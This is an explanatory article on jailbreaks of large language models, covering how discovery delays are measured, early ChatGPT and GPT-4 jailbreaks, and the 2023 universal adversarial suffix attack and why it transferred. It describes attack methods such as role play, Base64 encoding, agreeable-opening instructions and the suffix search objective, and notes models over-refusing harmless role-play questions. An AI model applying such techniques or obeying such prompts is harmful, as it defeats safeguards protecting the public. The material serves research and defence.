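# Jailbreaks found months after release, and what they show about testing before release

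## What a jailbreak is and how a delay in finding one is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes an AI model produce material its developer built safeguards to block. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies and power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test their models for jailbreaks before release, but outsiders still find new ones afterwards, sometimes within hours and sometimes only after months of public use. A late discovery may mean that the testers missed something they could have found, or that nobody at the time knew to look for it, and the two problems have different remedies. Telling them apart takes some care in defining a jailbreak and in choosing the dates used to measure the delay.

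### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers add refusal to a model through training. For part of the work in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to be useful but had not been trained against harm. Such a model answers dangerous questions without restriction.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two stages. In the first, the researchers add the company's written policy to a prompt, record a model's reasoning about the policy and its answer, and discard the examples that a second model judges unsafe. They then train on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. The second stage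 is reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and it is trained to produce higher-scoring ones.

OpenAI trained its earlier models with a score for refusing correctly, which made their behaviour depend closely on how a request was worded. Yuan and colleagues asked the model o3 the same technical question about setting off a firework charge in two ways. It answered the version worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5 they changed the score to the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness. A dangerous answer now scores zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative can still score above zero. In a controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer when the user's purpose was ambiguous and left safety about the same when the request was openly malicious.

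Neither method gives the model a rule that holds for every possible wording. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the general reason in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026): a model learns from its training examples an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse, and better examples make that boundary more accurate but never exact.

Developers put further checks around the model, such as safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues built two. One examines the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's launch, describes a two-step arrangement for cybersecurity,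 in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on the subject and a slower reasoning model decides what to block. For later models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model as it computes, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

These checks have drawbacks. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set that model's classifiers to block many requests it thought probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. With such checks in place, a user with a forbidden request has to get past several layers, so a flaw in the model alone may not be a flaw in the product people use.

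### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The survey *SoK* (2026) formally defines a jailbreak in terms of a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to P and sends the result, T(P), instead. A judge then compares the model's answer with P rather than T(P), because the transformation may have changed the text beyond recognition. The attack succeeds if the answer fulfills P.

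A trick counts as a jailbreak only if the model would have refused the plain request. If the model would have answered anyway, the trick added nothing, and the finding is about which requests the developer decided the model should refuse. Each verdict covers a single request, so a technique has to be tested on many. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. It is a poor measure of answer quality, because a yes-or-no judge may count both a thin answer and a complete one as successes.

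A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Sharma and colleagues care about the universal kind because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help at many steps and could not check the answers, so a trick that worked only once would be of little use. They tested for universal jailbreaks with ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a method had to get the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 405 people they invited found such a method. When the test required roughly the full detail of an unguarded model, the best attempt got answers to six of the ten questions, so the system passed but still leaked a good deal of information.

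Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on the vast majority of questions within one domain. CNAS uses the word for added text that works on many different requests, "even in potentially unrelated domains", such as the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days. A method that worked on all of chemistry and nothing else would clearly meet the first definition but less clearly the second. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know what range of requests the testers tried and how detailed an answer had to be. In a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic treats breadth as a matter of degree and gives a score of zero to a technique that works on a single software vulnerability. That seems more sensible, though most of the published findings classify jailbreaks only as universal or not.

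### What developers test before release

Pre-deployment testing covers everything done to a model and its safeguards before the public can use them. The form that takes the least work is a fixed set of harmful requests, often already wrapped in known jailbreaks, which testers can rerun on every new model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI had other models write the attacks. It took half of each set from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training, to see whether the resistance carried over. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps like this call for caution because OpenAI says the prompts in its system card's fixed sets were designed to break earlier models, so those models should be expected to score lower.

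A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody already has. Red-teaming is supposed to produce new ones. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model's safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the failures. Human experts can invent attacks, and they test the whole system, including parts that a benchmark would leave out. One participant in the exercise that Sharma and colleagues ran seemed at first to have a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked correctly, and an engineering error had let up to 128 more tokens through after it raised its flag.

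Programs can search for jailbreaks far more widely than people can. Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it for new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns of conversation. The attacks varied widely, but on themes that people had already thought of. Other programs carry out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the particular defence they face instead of coming from a fixed list. When OpenAI tests Astra against such attackers, it allows them multiple attempts and credits the model only if it withstands every one, which is a harder standard than an average. OpenAI ran both these tests and the fixed sets on the model without its classifiers, so the scores describe only one layer of the finished product.

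Developers also bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies whose staff try to break its safeguards. Anthropic let government testers see its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An ordinary attacker would not see those scores, so in that respect the test was more severe than real use. But only a small number of people took part, whereas after release anyone in the public can try.

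A test's coverage is the range of input types, languages, conversation lengths and attack methods it includes. The test will miss any flaw outside that range, whatever the model's score.

### Four dates

Four dates describe a jailbreak on a given model: the model's release, the discovery of the jailbreak, its publication and its repair. The discovery lag is the time from release to the first known discovery of a jailbreak that works on the model. The disclosure lag is the time from discovery to publication. Put together:

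publication − release = discovery lag + disclosure lag

Outsiders usually know only the two dates on the left, publication and release. Nobody can publish a jailbreak before finding it, so the disclosure lag is never negative, and the time from release to publication is an upper bound on the discovery lag. The bound can be loose because, under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected developers first and publish after an agreed period for repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, put that period at a few months in traditional software security. A developer may have known about a jailbreak for most of the time between a launch and the jailbreak's publication five months later.

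On 27 July 2023, researchers published a well-known adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search. Adding it to a request makes a model more likely to comply. It worked to differing degrees on several products, and each product has its own figure for the delay in finding it.

| Model or product | Release | Days to 27 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 239 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 135 |
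| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 9 |

The discovery of the suffix looks like an eight-month failure of testing in the first row, but the lag in the last row is only nine days. Both readings are valid because each lag is measured for one technique on one model. Nine days is little time to invent a method, run it and write it up, so the researchers probably had the method before Llama 2 came out. The Llama 2 figure therefore mostly measures how soon somebody tried an existing attack on that model. Success on a model other than the one an attack was developed on is called transfer.

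One technique can produce many pairs of jailbreak and model, each with its own discovery lag. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, published an advisory on two jailbreaks. One affected products from eight vendors, and the other affected products from seven. That makes fifteen discovery lags, even if each vendor had only one model on the market.

Sometimes a fifth date narrows the bound on when a jailbreak was found. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government restricted access to it after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's account does not give the day of the discovery, but it must have been no more than three days after release. On 30 June the company announced a repair, a new classifier that by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

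So even a repair date may mark when a jailbreak became much less effective, not when it stopped working. Some models have no repair date. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, so its developer, Meta, cannot recall or update every copy.

### Why the record misleads

The first known discovery of a jailbreak can fall well after the real one, because private discoveries leave no public date. A long recorded lag therefore does not show that nobody knew about the jailbreak earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who search for jailbreaks themselves and want the reporting rules changed, point out that the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic bind participants to confidentiality, in Anthropic's case even about jailbreaks the company has already fixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automatic reply.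 The month is public because he later chose to write about it. Criminals have even less reason to announce what they find. Some jailbreaks are found privately before release, which makes the lag negative. The UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, but the OpenAI system card gives only the effort, not the date.

Lists of known jailbreaks leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, which biases the measured lags in the other direction, making them look too short. A model released on 9 June 2026 had been out for 120 days by 7 October, so it could not have shown a discovery lag longer than that by then. Compared with ChatGPT's 239 days, a lag under 120 days would look like progress. This limit accounts for part of any apparent shortening of lags from older models to newer ones, and the average lag for known jailbreaks will be too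 low as long as some remain hidden.

Products also change after launch while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers may change as it learns from their use. If a product launches in November, an update in May introduces a flaw, and someone finds it in June, counting from launch gives a delay of seven months for a flaw that existed for one. Tests before launch could not have caught it. The figure of 239 days for ChatGPT may overstate the delay in this way, since OpenAI had updated the service several times by July 2023. The figure of nine days for Llama 2 does not have this problem, because the downloaded parameters did not change during that time.

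## Expert testing and the first public jailbreaks, November 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of the day users had found several ways around its safeguards. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that gathered examples from Twitter, shows people getting forbidden answers by asking for them as fiction, as a poem, as an actor's lines or as examples of what an AI should never write. Some attempts failed, including one in which ChatGPT refused a user who claimed to need the information to keep a novel accurate. The successful attempts used only ordinary language, and anyone with an account could try them.

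On 4 December the programmer Simon Willison noted that people were calling this "jailbreaking". He distinguished it from prompt injection, which attacks programs that paste untrusted text into the same prompt as trusted instructions. He also found that persistence helped, because ChatGPT took the earlier conversation into account and would start to comply after enough of it.

Developers fixed each trick separately. Leyla Hujer, whose firm Preamble worked with OpenAI, told Tech Monitor that testers usually try new tricks until one works, and the developer then adds it to the training data so that the model resists similar ones. She called this "tedious", and Preamble began setting language models against each other to speed it up. Alex Albert, a computer science student, built Jailbreak Chat, a website where users could share, vote on and adapt prompts. He argued in VICE's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking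 GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* that the more people test the models, the better.

The release-day post already expressed doubt that such repairs could succeed. It argued that as long as a model has a dangerous capability, somebody will find a way to use it, however much the developer adjusts the model's answers. One day of jailbreaks could not settle the question, because OpenAI had barely started on the repairs. GPT-4 was a better test, because OpenAI had months to prepare it and had seen how users jailbroke ChatGPT.

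### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. It began recruiting outside experts in August and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, economics, education, healthcare and AI alignment.

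The experts tested early versions of the model, including one with minimal safeguards, and later versions whose safeguards were still in development. One of them asked about making a dangerous chemical at home. An early version supplied the steps, and the launch version refused. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that OpenAI had collected extra training data to improve refusals on that subject. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric during training, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and penalising refusals of harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests, the finished model answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did.

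That figure measures performance on OpenAI's own set of prompts and does not show how much effort a determined user would need to jailbreak the model. Much of the experts' work also had a different purpose from that of the people on Jailbreak Chat. A chemist who gets a dangerous answer from a model with few safeguards has found something the finished model should refuse, but has not tried to get past the refusal. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, and had tested several similar versions in the preceding weeks.

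OpenAI writes in the system card that its testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced what they looked for. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that it designed and tested its safeguards "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view". It had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages but had not tested this robustly. As an example of the errors to expect, it describes a safeguard mistaking harmless text for hate speech in another cultural setting. It does not mention the opposite error, in which the model answers a harmful request because the request is in another language. Researchers later showed that this was a real weakness.

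OpenAI had also asked people to try to get around GPT-4's safeguards and trained the model on the results. It conceded that this "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks and published two jailbreaks that worked on the launch version. One was a role play in which the model answered as its own opposite. The other used the system message, which contains instructions a developer can give the model before a conversation starts. OpenAI called using the system message one of the most effective methods of breaking the model at the time.

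OpenAI therefore knew about both jailbreaks before the public had GPT-4, which makes their discovery lag negative. It released the model anyway, planning to watch for abuse and improve the model quickly. So a jailbreak that appeared soon after launch did not necessarily mean the testers had missed something.

### The first days of GPT-4

Public jailbreaks of GPT-4 appeared almost immediately. Adversa AI, a security firm, claimed to have found several problems in its first few hours of testing, though it had a commercial interest in being early. Albert had a jailbreak one day after the launch, according to VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*. He had to invent a new one because fewer than about 10% of the jailbreaks in his catalogue still worked. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, found one in less than two days. GPT-4 refused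 his blunt requests for hateful text but produced it when he hid the request inside a programming task.

When VICE reporters tried Kumar's prompts again a week after receiving them, some answers had changed. A request that had produced instructions for an overdose now produced advice on overcoming addiction. Another answer still opened with a hateful sentence but then became an appeal for tolerance. OpenAI appeared to have partly fixed the problem.

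The fixes for older jailbreaks also had limits. According to Albert's catalogue, most of the old prompts had stopped working on GPT-4. He went further when he told VICE that the model no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks. But OpenAI's own example in the system card was a role play, and in tests that spring, a role-play prompt from Albert's website got GPT-4 to answer three-quarters of a set of harmful requests.

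Some of these handwritten prompts also worked on other companies' models. SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of a Wired article, describes a "universal" jailbreak by the security researcher Alex Polyakov that worked on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chat, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. "Universal" here refers to the number of models, not the range of harmful requests. A mistake in one company's training would not easily explain why the same prompt worked on four products from different developers.

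### Two explanations for the failures

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* that the jailbreaks exploited two general weaknesses in safety training. One, which they called competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a user can add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer in an agreeable way. The model has been rewarded for following such instructions, and once it has begun agreeably, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text. To check that the wording mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, and the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%.

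They called the other weakness mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training uses far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training, so the model can interpret requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could decode requests in Base64, but its safety training probably contained none.

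To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. This made the test demanding, because the companies had used such examples to train their models to refuse. The researchers labelled every answer by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

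| Kind of input | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open the answer agreeably | 22% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Best role play from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Combination that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, each request had 28 chances to succeed, so the result does not show that any single method worked on everything. The combination in the row above comes much closer to a universal jailbreak. The researchers then tried it on 317 new requests that they had not looked at while designing their attacks. It succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so they had not simply fitted it to the first 32 requests.

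Claude's results are the best evidence on whether developers could patch jailbreaks one at a time. Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The training may have gone too far, since Claude refused even a harmless question inside those role plays. Yet some other attack still worked for each of the 32 requests, so blocking one kind of attack had left the model open to others.

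Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix this. In the training method behind GPT-4, part of the score rewards the model for staying close to its behaviour before safety training, so the conflict between objectives is built in. Larger models can also process more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it could not decode them, while GPT-4 could decode them and answered 34%. Testing GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have revealed this weakness in GPT-4.

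The explanation has held up as a hypothesis, but nobody outside the companies could check it against the training data. *Jailbroken* claims only indirect confirmation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for such failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets out to test mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually, which is also how the strongest attacks of 2023 worked.

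### Early and late discoveries

Jailbreaks based on competing objectives should be found early, because any model trained to be both helpful and safe has this conflict, and people can exploit it by trying guesses in plain language. Most of the release-day tricks seem to be of this kind. Wei and colleagues also put the "Do Anything Now" prompt in this category, because it overwhelms the model with instructions about the character it should play.

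Mismatched generalisation suggests where flaws will be, namely in any input that the model can read but its safety training left out. It is a poorer guide to when anyone will find them. Kumar's trick of hiding a request in code fits this description at least partly, and he found it in two days. Wei and colleagues also cite a post in which the computer scientist Boaz Barak announced that GPT-4 could be jailbroken in Morse code. The post must have appeared less than four months after the model's release. They published their own Base64 result within four months of GPT-4's launch and three months of Claude v1.3's, and had told both companies earlier.

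So an odd form of input did not guarantee a long delay. Morse code and Base64 are familiar to programmers, and many programmers were trying to break these models. Whether anyone would think of an input probably matters more than how odd it is. That can change, because models can suggest disguises themselves. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to disguise requests in a form it could understand, it produced Spanish written with numbers and symbols in place of letters.

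New capabilities make jailbreaks even harder to date. In the same tests, GPT-4 usually garbled requests written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but the researchers expected that a successor might read them properly. An attack that failed on one model could then work on the next from its first day, and testers who had dropped the attack after it failed would miss it.

### What automated attacks could find in June 2023

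Programs can search for inputs that no person would think to write, including strings with no meaning. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two such programs, ARCA and GBDA, on language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023). The programs could add up to 30 tokens to a user's message to try to make the model produce a chosen piece of toxic text.

ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, when its tokens came after the user's question. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had tuned it to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. The success rates alone were not enough to tell whether Vicuna was hard to attack or the programs were bad at attacking it.

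To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They put different strings in front of many short texts and had GPT-2 continue them, trying up to a million strings until they found some that produced a very rare next word. They then tested whether the programs could find a string that produced the same word. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the programs still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

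A failed search by either program was therefore very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a successful string exists. If ARCA misses 88.9% of such strings and finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 47%. The miss rate for Vicuna could have been different, since the test problems used GPT-2 and harmless words. Carlini and colleagues expected the programs to do even worse on a model with safety training.

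They had far more success with images. They attacked four versions of open models that accept pictures as well as text, and for each found an image that produced the toxic output they wanted. A program can adjust an image's pixels in tiny steps towards the desired output, whereas it can change text only by swapping whole tokens. The models convert images into the same kind of internal numbers they use for words, so the attacks proved that some such numbers would make the models misbehave, but not that any written text could have a similar effect.

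From this the researchers conjectured that a better automated text attack "may be able to induce harmful output" in a model that otherwise behaves as its developer intended. They thought their evidence was strong but said they could not prove it. They had no such attack on an aligned text model, and did not predict that one string would work on many requests or carry over to commercial chatbots. The abstract goes slightly further than the experiments when it cites brute-force searches as evidence about aligned models, because those searches were on GPT-2. A test of the conjecture came soon after, when other researchers published the adversarial suffix on 27 July.

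## The universal adversarial suffix of July 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues confirmed that conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published on 27 July 2023. Their program produced adversarial suffixes, most of them meaningless to a reader, and a single suffix could get a chat model to answer many different harmful requests. Suffixes developed on small open-weight models also worked on commercial products whose parameters the researchers had never seen, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The project's web page lists Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr among the authors, and both had also worked on the largely unsuccessful text searches of June.

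### The objective

An automated search needs a way to score each string it tries. In June, Carlini and colleagues had looked for strings that would make a model produce one chosen piece of toxic text. Zou and colleagues mostly set an easier target. For each harmful request they wrote the opening of a compliant answer, a few words that agree and repeat what the user asked for. They then looked for a suffix that made the model likely to begin that way. In words, the objective is:

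best suffix = the suffix that maximises the sum, over every request and every model, of log P(the model begins with a compliant opening, given the request and the suffix)

P stands for probability and log for logarithm. The opening is several tokens long, so its log-probability is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it.

The formula contains no part of the harmful answer, so the researchers did not need to know how to do any of the forbidden things. Zico Kolter (2023), one of the researchers, explained in a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that the opening was enough because a model that has begun to agree generally goes on to supply the rest. He added that this works much better when the model produces the opening itself than when an attacker pastes an agreeable reply into the conversation. Wei and colleagues had exploited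 the same tendency by telling the model how to begin.

Adding up logarithms favours suffixes that work on many requests. Suppose suffix A produces a compliant opening 90% of the time on one request and 0.01% of the time on another, while suffix B produces one 30% of the time on both. Adding the plain probabilities would favour A, by 0.90 to 0.60. Adding their natural logarithms favours B, by −2.4 to −9.3. A logarithm drops steeply as a probability nears zero, so failing almost completely on any request greatly lowers a suffix's total. The requests also cover unrelated subjects, so a suffix cannot score well by exploiting the wording of just one of them.

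The sum over models has a similar effect. A string that depends on a quirk of one model scores badly on the others, so a string that scores well on all of them is more likely to depend on something they share. If a commercial chatbot shares it too, the suffix should transfer, but the formula cannot guarantee this because the chatbot is not in the sum.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

The researchers built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful texts for the model to reproduce word for word and 500 harmful requests for it to try to carry out. They wrote some examples themselves and had an open model without safeguards generate the rest, on themes such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. An answer to a request counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt, even if its instructions were wrong.

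The researchers attacked the smallest versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, with full access to both models' parameters. For comparison, they ran AutoPrompt, a search program from 2020, with the same targets.

| Task | Vicuna, new program | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, new program | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an exact harmful text | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Comply, with a separate suffix for each request | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
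| Comply, with one suffix for the 25 requests used to find it | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| Comply, with that same suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

The bottom row is the evidence for universality. A suffix found with 25 requests worked almost as well on 100 others that were not used in the search, so it was not just fitted to the wording of the 25. The suffix meets the breadth requirement of even a demanding definition of a universal jailbreak, but the test barely measured how useful the answers were. GBDA, one of the two programs that had failed on Vicuna in June, did not exceed 6% on any of these tasks.

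Against Llama 2, suffixes tailored to single requests succeeded 56% of the time, yet one shared suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests. This looks odd because tailoring ought to be easier. A shared suffix that works on a request would also count as a tailored one. If the two groups of requests were about equally hard, working suffixes existed for at least 84% of them, and the tailored searches failed to find one for about a third of those requests. So even the best automated attack of its day could not reliably show that a model had no such flaw.

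### Transfer to commercial models

The researchers had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they were discussing their success against an open chatbot from Meta when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. They were surprised that it worked.

For the systematic test, the researchers developed two suffixes on Vicuna models alone and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models, then tried all three on 388 harmful requests. Some of the published success rates are inconsistent. The paper's running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but its results table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. The slides for *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, give 87% and 47%, which match the table after rounding. The figures below come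 from the results table.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to open the answer agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| At least one of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

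The headline numbers come from the bottom row, where each request had several chances to succeed. No single short suffix worked on even half of the requests on any of these models. A longer suffix worked on 79.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and asked what the user meant. So a suffix that was universal on Vicuna was far from universal on GPT-4. The bottom row is still the relevant one for someone who wants one particular answer, because they can try all the suffixes.

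GPT-4 answered 8% of the plain requests, so some of its answers in the lower rows of the table may not have been jailbreaks. PaLM 2, the model behind Bard, gives varying answers to the same input, so the researchers collected eight for each request and counted a success if any of them complied. By that measure, the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 36.1% of requests. The success rate for a single answer could have been anywhere from 4.5%, an eighth of that, to 36.1%.

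Adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, roughly the effect that summing over models should have. (The model labelled Claude 1 was Claude Instant, not the Claude v1.3 that Wei and colleagues attacked.) On GPT-4 the rate fell slightly. With only three suffixes in the comparison, chance could account for some of this. Zou and colleagues also found that as the search went on and the suffixes fit the open models better, the success rate on commercial models rose and then fell, which suggests that the later suffixes had begun to rely on peculiarities of the models used in the search.

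The suffixes also worked nearly every time on several open models that the search had not used. Pythia was one of these, but it complied about as often when simply asked to begin its reply agreeably, so the suffixes added little. They worked noticeably less often on ChatGLM-6B than on the others.

A little manual work made the attack much more effective. One of the researchers spent no more than 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The automated attack had almost no effect on Claude 2, but the researchers got at least one harmful answer from it after a person wrote a preliminary step in the conversation. A low success rate for the automated attack therefore did not mean that the model could resist a person who combined the suffix with other methods.

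### Why the suffixes transferred

Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, so it was in some sense a small copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable commercial model, and they warn that the lower attack success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 may therefore be weak evidence that those models resist attacks better.

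The explanation fits the bottom row of the table but not the row for suffixes from Vicuna alone, where the effect should be clearest. There, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are all between 31% and 35%, although PaLM 2 comes from a different company and had eight chances. Copying also doesn't explain how Claude 1 reached 37.6%, so it seems to be at most a partial explanation.

Zou and colleagues proposed testing this directly by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on the originals improved. The paper reports something close to that test. Suffixes developed on open models that had learned from Claude's answers transferred better, on average, than suffixes from the other source models tried. But that average covers a group of commercial models, so it does not show whether the gain was larger on Claude, as the explanation predicts.

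By December, Kolter doubted that copying explained why the suffix worked on other companies' models, and he dismissed similarity of design. He thought the most likely cause was the text that models learn from before any safety training, much of which probably comes from the same sources. On this view, a string that looks random to a person may reflect a real pattern in that text, which a model learns because it helps with prediction, and any model trained on similar text would tend to learn it too. He said this was a guess and that nobody knew the answer.

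Parts of some strings are almost readable, which gives this idea a little support. One string contains a garbled instruction to begin the reply agreeably, which is close to what the search was designed to achieve. Others contain a version of a trick that people had already found by hand. The program started from arbitrary text and was given neither the instruction nor the trick. Kolter took some hope from this, since it may mean that there are fewer kinds of working suffix than the enormous number of possible strings suggests.

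Transfer let outsiders attack models whose parameters were secret. They couldn't run the search on such a model directly, but they could run it on a model with public parameters and paste the resulting suffix into the company's product.

### Why the discovery took so long

The suffix became public eight months after ChatGPT's release, but most of the techniques behind it were older than ChatGPT. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found short strings, known as universal triggers, that caused errors across many different inputs. Triggers made on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. Zou and colleagues describe their search as a minor adjustment of AutoPrompt, which dates from 2020.

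The AutoPrompt results help separate the effect of the search program from the effect of the target. When AutoPrompt had to make the models reproduce an exact text, it succeeded 25% of the time on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. With a compliant opening as the target and a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded 95% and 45% of the time. Part of the difference arises because any attempt to comply counts as a success, while an exact text must match word for word. Even so, with the right target, a program from 2020 could jailbreak Vicuna about as well as the new one, though the new program's better search mattered far more on Llama 2.

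Zou and colleagues surmise that nobody had combined these parts before because earlier researchers mostly attacked programs that classify text, for example as positive or negative. The difficulty in that work was to change the text without changing its true meaning, and fooling a classifier with gibberish would have proved nothing. In their view, gibberish became interesting only once models could do something harmful in response to it.

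Access to suitable models was probably a further obstacle for outsiders. The search requires access to the parameters of a model that refuses requests, because, as Kolter pointed out, a model without safety training complies easily. GPT-2 was freely available but had not been trained to refuse. Meta's first LLaMA model became available to anyone in early 2023 through what the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* calls a security breach, and other developers then built Vicuna and Guanaco on it. This suggests that outsiders could not have developed these suffixes much earlier and needed only a few months once they had the models. Zou and colleagues do not give this reason themselves, but they write that such an attack made sense only with the recent arrival of sufficiently powerful models.

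The suffixes in the transfer tests came from Vicuna and Guanaco, so the attack on commercial chatbots did not depend on Meta's release of Llama 2 nine days before the paper. The newsletter, however, attributes the attack to the study of Llama 2.

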